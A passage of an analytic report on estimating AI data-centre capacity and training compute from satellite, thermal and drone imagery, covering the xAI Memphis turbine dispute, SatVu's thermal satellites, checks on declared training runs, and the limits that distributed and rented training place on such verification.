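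Epoch AI then allowed for empty racks. Its cooling model gave 286 megawatts of IT power for the four finished buildings, but the register lists 216 megawatts for them once Building 2 opens. That is about 76% of the modelled figure, which matches the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding district. A district average could be well off for a particular building, especially a new one that Huawei is still filling. Epoch AI estimates that the three operating buildings have about 81,000 H100-equivalents. They would have about 107,000 if every rack were full and about 53,000 if half were, both within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

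Occupancy measures how much equipment is in the building, not how much of it is working. (It is also separate from the 910C's performance, which by coincidence is about 0.76 of an H100's.)

### Counting turbines in Memphis

At xAI's first Memphis data centre, opponents photographed the gas turbines and then flew back to see which ones were hot. *'How come I can't breathe?'* (Wittenberg, 2025) describes how the official number of turbines kept changing. In the summer of 2024, the local utility and chamber of commerce suggested that there were 18. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15, which it said would be permanent. Aerial photographs from the end of March showed 35.

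The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, replied that only 15 of the turbines were running and that the rest were for backup. In late April, environmental groups sent up a plane with thermal cameras and found 33 turbines giving off significant heat. It is unlikely that 18 turbines had all just stopped or were being tested at once. The survey is strong evidence that far more than 15 were running during the flight, but it doesn't show how much power each was producing or how many had been running when the mayor spoke.

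That spring, xAI had applied for an air permit for 15 turbines but had none for any of them, and the dispute was over whether it needed one. The Federation of American Scientists and Data Center Dynamics both wrongly describe 15 as the number it already had permission for.

xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, argued that temporary sources can stay in place for up to 364 days without a permit. Lynn said that xAI would keep seven of the turbines, fit them with pollution controls, bring in another eight and gradually remove the other 28. In June the company told the Associated Press that its temporary units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws", as reported by Sainz (2025), in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*.

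The regulator, the Shelby County Health Department, had taken a similar view, writing in August 2024 that it had no authority over "mobile" turbines and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed. But in November 2024 an EPA official told the department that the agency needed more information and would formally review the question. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group that opposed the turbines, argued that the exemption was for smaller generators and that turbines this size needed permits even if they were portable.

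The department granted the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025 and said that xAI had met all applicable regulations, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 turbines still at the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The EPA later sided with the critics on the main legal point, writing when it revised its turbine rules that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The passage is quoted by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that also opposed xAI.

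Two months before the July image, the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) said that xAI had connected the first phase of the data centre to 150 megawatts of grid power on 1 May. About half of the operating turbines would stay to supply the second phase, and xAI would remove the others within two months. The July image still shows 24 turbines, and half of 33 would be 16 or 17, so the removal seems to have taken longer than planned. An ordinary photograph was enough to check how many turbines xAI had removed, but not how many of the remaining ones were running.

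*'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Floodlight, later used thermal drone footage of the turbines that xAI installed across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Such flights need permission to use the airspace, so a government trying to monitor a rival's data centres would usually have to rely on satellites.

### Thermal images from orbit

SatVu, a British company, sells the sharpest commercial thermal images from space. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, carried a mid-wave infrared camera with a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to the European Space Agency. SatVu launched it in June 2023 and it failed after roughly six months, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has the same resolution. In July, Martin (2026) announced in *SatVu’s HotSat-2 Commercial Operations Begin*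 that it had entered commercial service. Martin was writing for Seraphim, a SatVu investor.

In a thermal image with 3.5-metre pixels, a data hall 300 metres long spans about 86 pixels. The large cooling-tower fans in Omaha would each span one or two pixels, and a typical chiller fan less than a third of one. An analyst might therefore be able to see that a row of chillers was warm, but not which of its fans were turning.

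SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) goes further, telling investors that thermal images can prove that a data centre has opened, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and can show which substations are under load. SatVu published it in January, after HotSat-1 had failed and before HotSat-2 had launched. The article's close-up example is the bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It also promises round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", which cannot be right because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

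The first pictures from HotSat-2 offer some support for the general idea. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite recorded activity at a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. The other two sites in the release were a refinery in India and a gas plant in Australia. Refineries have furnaces and flares that are far hotter than a chiller, and SatVu chose which pictures to publish, so this success is weak evidence of how often the method would work on data centres.

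An independent test would be fairly simple to design. Several data-centre owners could record their power use while HotSat-2 photographed the sites, and analysts who had not seen the records could judge which buildings were running. The sample would need to include finished but empty buildings and a range of weather. Low-altitude surveys are only partial substitutes for this test, because a drone is close enough to record individual pieces of equipment. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that a thermal drone confirmed that two units at OpenAI's Abilene site were operating, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images for the same purpose.

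### From snapshots to energy use

To estimate the energy a site has used, an analyst needs its average power over the whole period:

energy = average power × time

A satellite image shows a site at only one instant. Epoch AI's Horinger entry is based on seven high-resolution images. Suppose an analyst had seven images of some other site, taken at random times, and it was running in five of them. The best estimate would be that it ran 71% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval would be 29% to 96%. Real images aren't taken at random times, because most optical satellites pass over a place at about the same hour each day, usually in the morning. A data centre's operator can also look up when they are due.

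Even hundreds of images would show the analyst only how often the site was running, not how much power it was using, because a moving fan could be cooling a half-empty hall or a full one. Thermal images contain more information, but surface temperature also depends on wind, sunshine and how fast air flows through the equipment. Converting temperature to megawatts is especially difficult for an evaporative tower, because much of the heat leaves in the water vapour without making the tower much hotter.

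The images are more useful for setting an upper limit. Epoch AI attributes about 83 megawatts to Building 5 at Horinger. If the building had run at that level from 12 May to 18 August 2026, it would have used about 195 gigawatt-hours. It probably used much less, since it was still unfinished in May. If it opened just before the August image, it used almost nothing. More frequent images would narrow that range by dating the opening more precisely. The analyst would still have to assume an average load, such as the 60–80% of capacity that Epoch AI finds at large AI data centres.

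### Training and serving users

A chip gives off heat whether it is training a model or answering users' questions (inference). Inference alone can fill a very large site, so an analyst who treats every large AI site as a training site could be wrong. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. They would form one of the largest known groups of Huawei AI chips. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and does not currently plan to train models on them.

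The type of server often doesn't show whether a site is used for training or inference either. Huawei's servers at Horinger, for example, can do both. Changes in power use could in principle help to tell the two apart. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, and their power use can rise and fall sharply within seconds as they switch between calculating and exchanging data. Power use for inference depends more on when people are awake and using the service. A meter on the power line might record either pattern, but satellites pass too seldom to follow changes from second to second, and the water in a cooling system warms and cools too slowly to reproduce them. Batteries can also smooth the power drawn from the grid.

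For some operators, even a continuous record would not show whether the chips are training models or answering questions. A company can answer questions during the day and train models on the same chips at night, which would keep its power use fairly steady. Reinforcement learning, now a common part of training, makes the two uses even harder to distinguish. The model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. While it generates them, the chips do much the same work as when they answer customers. DeepSeek could also change its plans and train a model on its 160,000 chips without altering anything outside the building.

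## Checking a declared training run against a known site

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model at a particular data centre, between two dates, using a certain number of operations. An outsider who has estimated the site's capacity can calculate what it could have computed in that time and compare the result with the declaration. This takes one more term than the general formula for training compute, because a run doesn't always have a site to itself:

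training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration × share of the site used

The first two terms together are the site's capacity, the only quantity in the formula that analysts can estimate from imagery. However, imagery also shows when a building was ready for use.

### A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents

Take a hypothetical site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that runs at 30% utilisation for 100 days, with every chip working on one model:

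1. 100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 = 1.98 × 10^20 operations per second at peak
2. 1.98 × 10^20 × 30% = 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second in practice
3. 5.9 × 10^19 × 8.64 million seconds = about 5 × 10^26 operations

This is close to Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4's training, which are about 100,000 H100-equivalents and 5 × 10^26 operations. Since both figures come from the same source, the match gives a sense of scale but doesn't test the formula.

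An outsider would know none of the inputs exactly. The table gives a plausible range for each.

| Term | First calculation | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 71,000–140,000 | 2 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 20–40% | 2 |
| Duration | 100 days | 30–180 days | 6 |
| Share of the site used | 100% | 25–100% | 4 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 | 94 |

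The top of the range is nearly a hundred times the bottom, and capacity accounts for only a factor of two of that. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so the range spans almost three years of growth.

The four terms are unlikely to all be at their highest or lowest values at once. If they vary independently, and equal percentage changes within each range are equally likely, about nine results in ten fall between 5 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^26. The first calculation is near the top of this narrower range because it assumes that the run used the whole site. A perfect chip count would reduce the ratio between the top and bottom of this range only from 10.5 to 9.6.

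### Where the ranges come from

The range for capacity assumes that power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, as Epoch AI expects most of its own to be. It also assumes that the analyst has identified the chips correctly. Without that second assumption, the range would be much wider.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs. More recent figures are lower. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the main training phase at two Chinese companies, whose chips had slower memory and connections than the H100. Many newer models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the chips have to exchange a lot of data to send it to the right ones. *Scalable Training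 of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a test of such a model on 1,024 H100s. Each chip performed 368 trillion operations per second, about 19% of its 8-bit peak, even though the engineers had forced the work to spread evenly.

A declared utilisation figure also means little without the number format. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit performance, so a run that achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak counts as only 20% in the table. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 6,144 chips that normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When engineers switched to 16-bit alone for debugging, each chip's output stayed roughly constant, but that output was a much larger percentage of the 16-bit peak than of the mixed-format peak.

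Reflection AI has published most of these details in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Utilisation averaged 18% of the 16-bit peak, and only 77% of the time went into work that the final model retained. The rest went mostly on failures, restarts and repeated steps. Useful computation over the whole period therefore averaged about 7% of the 8-bit peak. If the hypothetical site ran that inefficiently, the bottom of its range would fall from 2 × 10^25 to about 6 × 10^24.

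Beam's 21.9 days are also below the table's range for duration. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. It finds that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. The table's upper limit of 180 days may therefore soon be too low. If the developer declares true start and end dates, duration is no longer uncertain, and the table's overall range shrinks from a factor of 94 to about 16.

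The share of the site used is the hardest term to support with evidence. Even for a dedicated run, Reflection AI used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the others mainly as spares. The 96 racks would have held 6,912 chips, so an analyst who counted every chip correctly would have overestimated the number used in the run by an eighth. The cluster also spent 1.7 of the 21.9 days on other work.

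The share is much smaller across a whole company. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. But a company can devote one site to a single run for a few months and do its experiments elsewhere, so the table's lower limit of 25% is a judgement.

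### Catching a declaration that is too high

An analyst can set a ceiling on a run's compute without knowing utilisation or the run's share of the site, by assuming that every chip worked at its peak the whole time. Over 100 days, the hypothetical site could perform at most 1.7 × 10^27 operations, or 2.4 × 10^27 if its true capacity is 1.4 times the estimate. A developer who declared 5 × 10^27 for that site and period would be wrong about the total, the place or the dates, unless the analyst had badly misjudged the chips. If utilisation is no higher than 40%, the estimated capacity gives a ceiling of about 7 × 10^26. A declaration between 7 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^27 would justify asking for more evidence.

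Dated images make the ceiling more precise. Suppose a developer declared a run at Huawei's Horinger campus from 1 March to 9 June 2026. Epoch AI puts the site's operating capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents on 5 March and 41,000 on 12 May, after Building 4 had opened. If the building opened just after the March image, the ceiling for the whole run would be about 7 × 10^26 operations. If it opened on the day of the May image, the ceiling would be about 4 × 10^26. A declaration of 3 × 10^27 operations would fail the check in either case, as would a claim that the run took place there in January 2025, when no building was operating.

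A company might overstate a run's compute to impress customers or investors. A treaty partner could have a more serious reason, because the proposed accounting systems require a state to explain what all its chips were doing. Suppose a state reported that a permitted run had used 80% of a site's capacity when it had used 40%. The false report would account for another 40% that the state could use for a secret run. Satellite images would expose this only if the state's declarations for the site added up to more compute than the site could have supplied.

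### Why images cannot catch one that is too low

A developer that wants to avoid regulation has an incentive to understate its training compute. At 30% utilisation, the hypothetical site could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in two days. If its owner declared a run of 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, the images would be consistent with that figure and also with a run fifty times as large, because companies normally leave some capacity unused or use it for other work.

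Developers don't always train the largest model they can, either. Each new GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for its main training phase. But OpenAI broke the trend, so an estimate of GPT-5's training compute based on it, or on the size of OpenAI's data centres, would probably have been far too high.

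Even proof that every chip was busy would not show that a declaration was too low. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers lets them leave out work such as safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, as well as the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one (distillation). A developer could therefore use 10^26 operations to train a parent model that it never released and correctly leave them out of the smaller model's total. The developer would still have to count the computing used to generate unpublished training data with the parent, including data it later discarded.

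Images can still narrow the search for large runs by ruling out small sites. At 40% utilisation for 180 days, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 8,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends first excluding computing capacity that could not support a large run, then checking how the rest is used. In Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, satellites help to find hidden facilities, while checks on declared runs depend on methods such as repeating some of the declared calculations.

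The limit applies to undeclared use of a known site, whereas the existence of an undeclared site contradicts the declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives satellites the role of finding such sites, saying that they can detect "major discrepancies between declared and actual infrastructure".

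### How researchers estimate training compute now

Most published estimates of training compute don't use imagery. Sometimes the developer gives the figure. If not, Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data, which avoids guessing utilisation. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation uses only the parameters active for each token. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using its total of 501.3 billion parameters would wrongly give 7 × 10^25.

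If a developer doesn't give those figures but describes its hardware, Epoch AI estimates compute by multiplying chip-time by peak speed and utilisation. For ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model, it used a reported 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip, assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and calculated 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

The last resort is to compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve of scores against compute and uses it to estimate how much compute would produce the new model's score. The estimate depends on the models being similarly efficient. A developer with better algorithms or data could reach the same scores with less compute, and the method would then overestimate the compute used.

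Epoch AI labels its estimates by how uncertain they are. It expects nine in ten "confident" figures to be within a factor of 3 of the truth. For "likely" figures the factor is 10, and for "speculative" ones 31. Its estimate for GPT-4, which rests largely on second-hand reports, is labeled "speculative".

Beam is a rare case in which outsiders can compare two methods of estimating training compute. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak 16-bit speed, average utilisation, the run's duration and the share of productive time gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about 8% more than the estimate from parameters and tokens. The two methods are not fully independent, because Reflection AI calculated utilisation from the number of active parameters and the speed at which the chips processed tokens. The comparison would expose an arithmetic error, but a developer who understated the number of tokens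 could understate utilisation to match.

Both figures also leave out Beam's reinforcement learning, which took about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip-time of the main phase. Most of those chips were generating answers for the model to learn from. The utilisation during reinforcement learning is unpublished, and Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. With the first range, Beam's total would be between 6 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which spans the EU's legal threshold. With the second, it would be between 4 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

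Few developers publish as much as Reflection AI. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined the documents for 41 releases of openly available models, using 24 criteria from an existing transparency index. Only two releases fully met the criterion for the compute used in the final training run, and only two met the one for duration. The criteria are strict, and some developers who failed had given partial information, such as chip-hours. Scores also tended to fall within model families. Across 24 pairs of consecutive releases, the overall score fell in 11 and rose in six. On the computing criteria, releases lost credit ten times and gained it six times. The study covers only models that people can download, so it isn't direct evidence about closed models such as GPT-5.

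Imagery is most useful when a developer discloses little, because the developer doesn't control it. A speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations ranges from about 2 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28. If an analyst knew that the run took place at the hypothetical site, at no more than 40% utilisation and for no more than 180 days, the top of that range would fall to about 2 × 10^27 and the bottom would not change. For a model like Beam, whose developer has published its size and training data, a satellite picture would add little to the estimate of total compute, but it could help to check whether the stated chips existed.

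### What a checkable declaration contains

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* is already a template for much of this information. It is part of a code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's transparency chapter dates from 10 July 2025, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The table compares the fields the AI Office can request with what an outsider would need.

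| Item | Use to an outsider | In the EU form? |
|---|---|---|
| Site and buildings | Shows which capacity estimate to use | No |
| Start and end dates, with long pauses | Shows whether the buildings were open, and sets the ceiling | Duration in days |
| Chip types and the number in the run | Can be compared with the site's power | Chip-days for each type |
| Number format and average utilisation | Allows the total to be recalculated | No separate fields |
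| Operations in each stage of training | Shows what the total includes | One total, to two significant figures |
| Active parameters and training tokens | Allows a second calculation | Total parameters and amount of data |
| Energy used | Can be compared with the site's power and duration | Yes, if the developer can estimate it |
| Other work at the site during the run | Accounts for the remaining capacity | No |

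Even the figures the form asks for can be coarse. Developers may give chip-days to one significant figure, so "1 × 10^5" could mean nearly 150,000. National authorities receive even less precise figures, with the duration given as a broad range and the number of operations only to the nearest power of ten.

A declaration also has to say whether the developer started from an existing model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters improved an open Chinese model, Qwen3.5-397B, using at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at a time. These would need less than a megawatt, so almost any data centre could host the work. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the cumulative total should include the compute used to train the original model. An outsider who compared that total with the capacity of the site where Thomson Reuters did its own training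 might wrongly conclude that the declaration was too high.

Declared energy use provides a further check, because a developer who changes one figure has to change the others to match. If the hypothetical site used GB200 chips, it would need about 84 megawatts of IT power and could use about 200 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. A developer who declared that much energy but only 5 × 10^25 operations would be reporting a utilisation of about 3%, and would have to explain why it was so low. But if the developer declared that the same run used 20 gigawatt-hours and a tenth of the site, the figures would be consistent.

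To test that story, an outsider would need the last item in the table, an account of what the other chips were doing. That account matters even when the declared run is large. If a developer declared a run that used a quarter of the site for 100 days and left the rest unexplained, the remaining chips could have trained a second model with about 4 × 10^26 operations.

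## Training spread over several sites or run on rented cloud capacity

The checks on a declared training run assumed that one known developer used one known site. That assumption fails when a developer spreads a run over several sites, because an outsider may see every building but not the cables that let them work together. It also fails when a developer rents chips, since an outsider who sees the building can't see who is using it.

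### How developers divide a run between data centres

The simplest way to train a model across several sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch of training text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would improve the model on that text. The sites combine their gradients, apply the same changes to every copy and start the next batch. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models this way, using several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

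After each batch, the sites have to exchange gradients about as large as the model itself, and the chips may sit idle until they finish:

synchronisation time = travel time along the cable + size of the gradients ÷ bandwidth

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power station with spare capacity.

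1. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days. Each batch of 1.1 billion tokens takes about 5 seconds.
2. To slow the run by no more than 5%, the sites have a quarter of a second to exchange gradients.
3. Light needs about 0.02 seconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre that link the sites.
4. With a bandwidth of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second between neighbouring sites, the whole exchange takes about 0.22 seconds.

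That bandwidth is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The training run would use about 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's.

The same method is far too slow over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed.

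### Ways to send less data

Developers can reduce how often sites need to communicate by letting each one train alone for many steps before it shares its results. In tests of one such method, DiLoCo, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a third.

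Developers can also round each number in the gradient to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange. These methods all lose some accuracy, but they can be combined. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a Google simulation in which eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198, little enough for a good home fibre connection to carry.

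Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because the chips that generate answers only need a fresh copy of the model from time to time. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with the training chips in one data centre and the answer-generating chips in another. At first, every generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for each new copy. With an improved system, only the first two chips waited 2.5 seconds for the slow link, and the others copied the model from nearby chips in under half a second. An outsider could easily mistake the second data centre for one that serves customers, even if it supplied most of the chip-time for the training run.

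### The largest documented runs

The runs in the table below range from tests by large companies to projects that anyone could join. The training compute figures come from parameter and token counts.

| Run | Where the chips were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B test, Nvidia | About 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of the speed at a single site |
| 12-billion-parameter model, Google | Four US regions, linked at 2–5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation |
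| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines on the internet, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days |
| Snellius, LUMI and Frontier | Three supercomputers on two continents, up to 7,400 km apart | Ran for 23.8 hours, with sites dropping out four times |

Nvidia's test is the best evidence that distance alone need not slow a training run much, although it used 3,000 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier run uses. Gemini 2.5 was a frontier model, but Google has not published how many chips or sites it used to train the model, and Epoch AI describes the buildings as close together.

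Covenant-72B is the largest of the internet runs. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results compressed more than 146-fold (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time. Because this is a share of time, it can't be used as the utilisation figure in an estimate of training compute. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

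One distributed training run had at least 70 participants. Each participant's eight chips would need only about 17 kilowatts, less than two ordinary server racks use, so satellite imagery can't reveal them. Outsiders know about the run because its organisers wanted publicity and recorded the participants on a public blockchain, which the organisers of a secret run would not do.

During the training of Pluralis-8B, each machine held only some of the model's layers and passed its results to the next, a method called pipeline parallelism. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s in one place. No participant ever had the whole model, so an inspector who seized one machine would have found only part of it.

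Governments can link their own computers too. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), which describes the three-supercomputer run, calls the method "operational rather than competitive". *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a system that three US nuclear weapons laboratories use to train shared models on separate supercomputers, some of them classified. Each laboratory keeps its own data and exchanges only the model's parameters with the others.

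Training runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubted that the trends would continue, because volunteers would have to assemble so many chips. Growth may have slowed, since neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B used more than twice the compute of the largest runs Epoch AI already knew of. But Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. A training run of that size would pass the EU's threshold without using any building that an analyst would notice.

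### One large site or twenty small ones

A developer with a gigawatt of IT power at one site and the same chips as Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents there. If it split that power evenly over twenty sites, each would have 50 megawatts and about 59,000 H100-equivalents.

A single site with all of the developer's capacity would be one of the largest in the world, and analysts would almost certainly find it. If the developer split the capacity among twenty sites, each would be below 100 megawatts, the size under which Epoch AI acknowledges that its register may miss many data centres. But splitting the capacity doesn't necessarily help a developer who wants to hide all of it. If analysts had only a 10% chance of finding each small site, independent of the others, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the developer used the same successful disguise at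 every site, the chances would not be independent, and analysts might miss all twenty.

Finding all the sites is much harder than finding one. If analysts had an independent 90% chance of finding each of twenty sites, they would find all twenty only 12% of the time. A treaty partner looking for evidence of cheating might need to find just one undeclared site, but a partner estimating the largest training run a rival could carry out needs to find them all.

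The analyst also has to know which sites work together. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, one of the small sites could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, and all twenty together about 6 × 10^27. An analyst who found every site and estimated its capacity perfectly, but assumed that each worked alone, would underestimate the largest possible run by a factor of twenty.

Satellite images offer little help in telling whether separate sites are training a model together. Reeves could follow power lines to Soviet uranium plants because builders had cut wide strips through the forest. Fibre is usually underground, often beside a road, and looks the same whatever data it carries. A developer may not even need to lay new cable. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system that joins data centres 83 kilometres apart through "dark" fibre, which is already in the ground but unused. The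 link carries 136 terabits per second. With methods like DiLoCo, a developer could use a tiny fraction of that, and the traffic would be hard to identify even for someone with access to the cable.

A cautious analyst can add up all the sites that one company controls and treat the total as an upper limit on its training compute. Heim and Pilz told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that fears about decentralised training were overstated because, although there may be more data centres, only around a dozen companies own them. Adding up sites works well for companies that train in their own buildings. It works less well for a government that can divide ownership among front companies, and it doesn't cover volunteers on the internet.

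Twenty sites of 50 megawatts would also be an unusual choice for a company that isn't trying to hide its training. Epoch AI expects companies that spread training over several sites to use sites of several hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each, which analysts could find about as easily as today's sites.

### Whether companies have spread out

In November 2025, Epoch AI thought companies probably wouldn't need to decentralise training for at least two years. It expected the largest run in late 2027 to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin to have twice that many. Its best guess was that training at single sites would remain the norm, though it said this was "far from clear".

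The argument about capacity has held up so far. On the same trend, the largest run in late 2026 would need about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 had more than twice that by June. But companies have prepared to train across sites. Later in November 2025, Microsoft announced in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it had connected its Wisconsin site to a new one in Atlanta so that both could work on the same training job. The sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft had laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre for its AI network, and said it was spreading out because of the availability of land and power. It was advertising a product, however, and named no model it had trained across the two sites.

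Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that limits on power and cooling were forcing the largest clusters to spread across several data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect those centres. The limits can't be absolute, since Colossus 2 has several hundred thousand chips at one site.

Meta's gigawatt-scale Prometheus cluster is partly in Meta's own buildings and partly in other companies' data centres. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits the first phase of the cluster with making Meta's Muse models possible. Meta thinks of Prometheus as one cluster, but an analyst who found only Meta's own buildings would miss the rest of it.

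Epoch AI was therefore right that companies could keep training at single sites, at least for the first of the two years it considered. It is harder to tell whether they did, because few developers disclose where they train. Google had already used several data centres to train Gemini 2.5.

### Three users at Colossus 2

Renting complicates estimates even for a single site that analysts know well. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as owned by SpaceXAI, the AI business of xAI's parent company, and used by SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers. Epoch AI learned of the two outside users from news of SpaceX's partnership with Cursor and of an agreement for Anthropic to use the site from June 2026. Its images from April and June show new coolers and a half-finished roof, but no sign of Anthropic's arrival.

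The entry doesn't give each user's share of the chips. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, the whole site could perform about 5.7 × 10^27 operations. A tenant with only 5% of the chips could perform nearly 3 × 10^26, well above the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The estimate of the site's capacity therefore gives little more than an upper limit on the compute available to any one of the three users.

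News of a rental agreement can still expose a false declaration. If Anthropic declared that it had trained a model at Colossus 2 in March 2026, that would conflict with the reported start date of the rental.

Financial filings can reveal more. SpaceX's filing gave the number of chips at Colossus 2, and *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the same money would pay for about 7 gigawatts. This comparison indicates only the scale, because rent may also cover electricity and the owner's profit, and the payments will be spread over years. The total also doesn't show which chips Anthropic will use, or where. A company that isn't selling shares to the public usually doesn't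 have to publish any of this.

### Renting across borders

The tenant, the building and the building's operator can also each be in a different country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value, which the paper uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. This figure is an initial estimate from public data.

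According to the study, the US government could regulate a large share of foreign computing capacity through American operators, even after the chips have left the country, and other governments may have less control than they expect over data centres on their own territory. But the study covers operators, not tenants, so a data centre in Malaysia that an American company runs and rents to a Chinese one would count as American.

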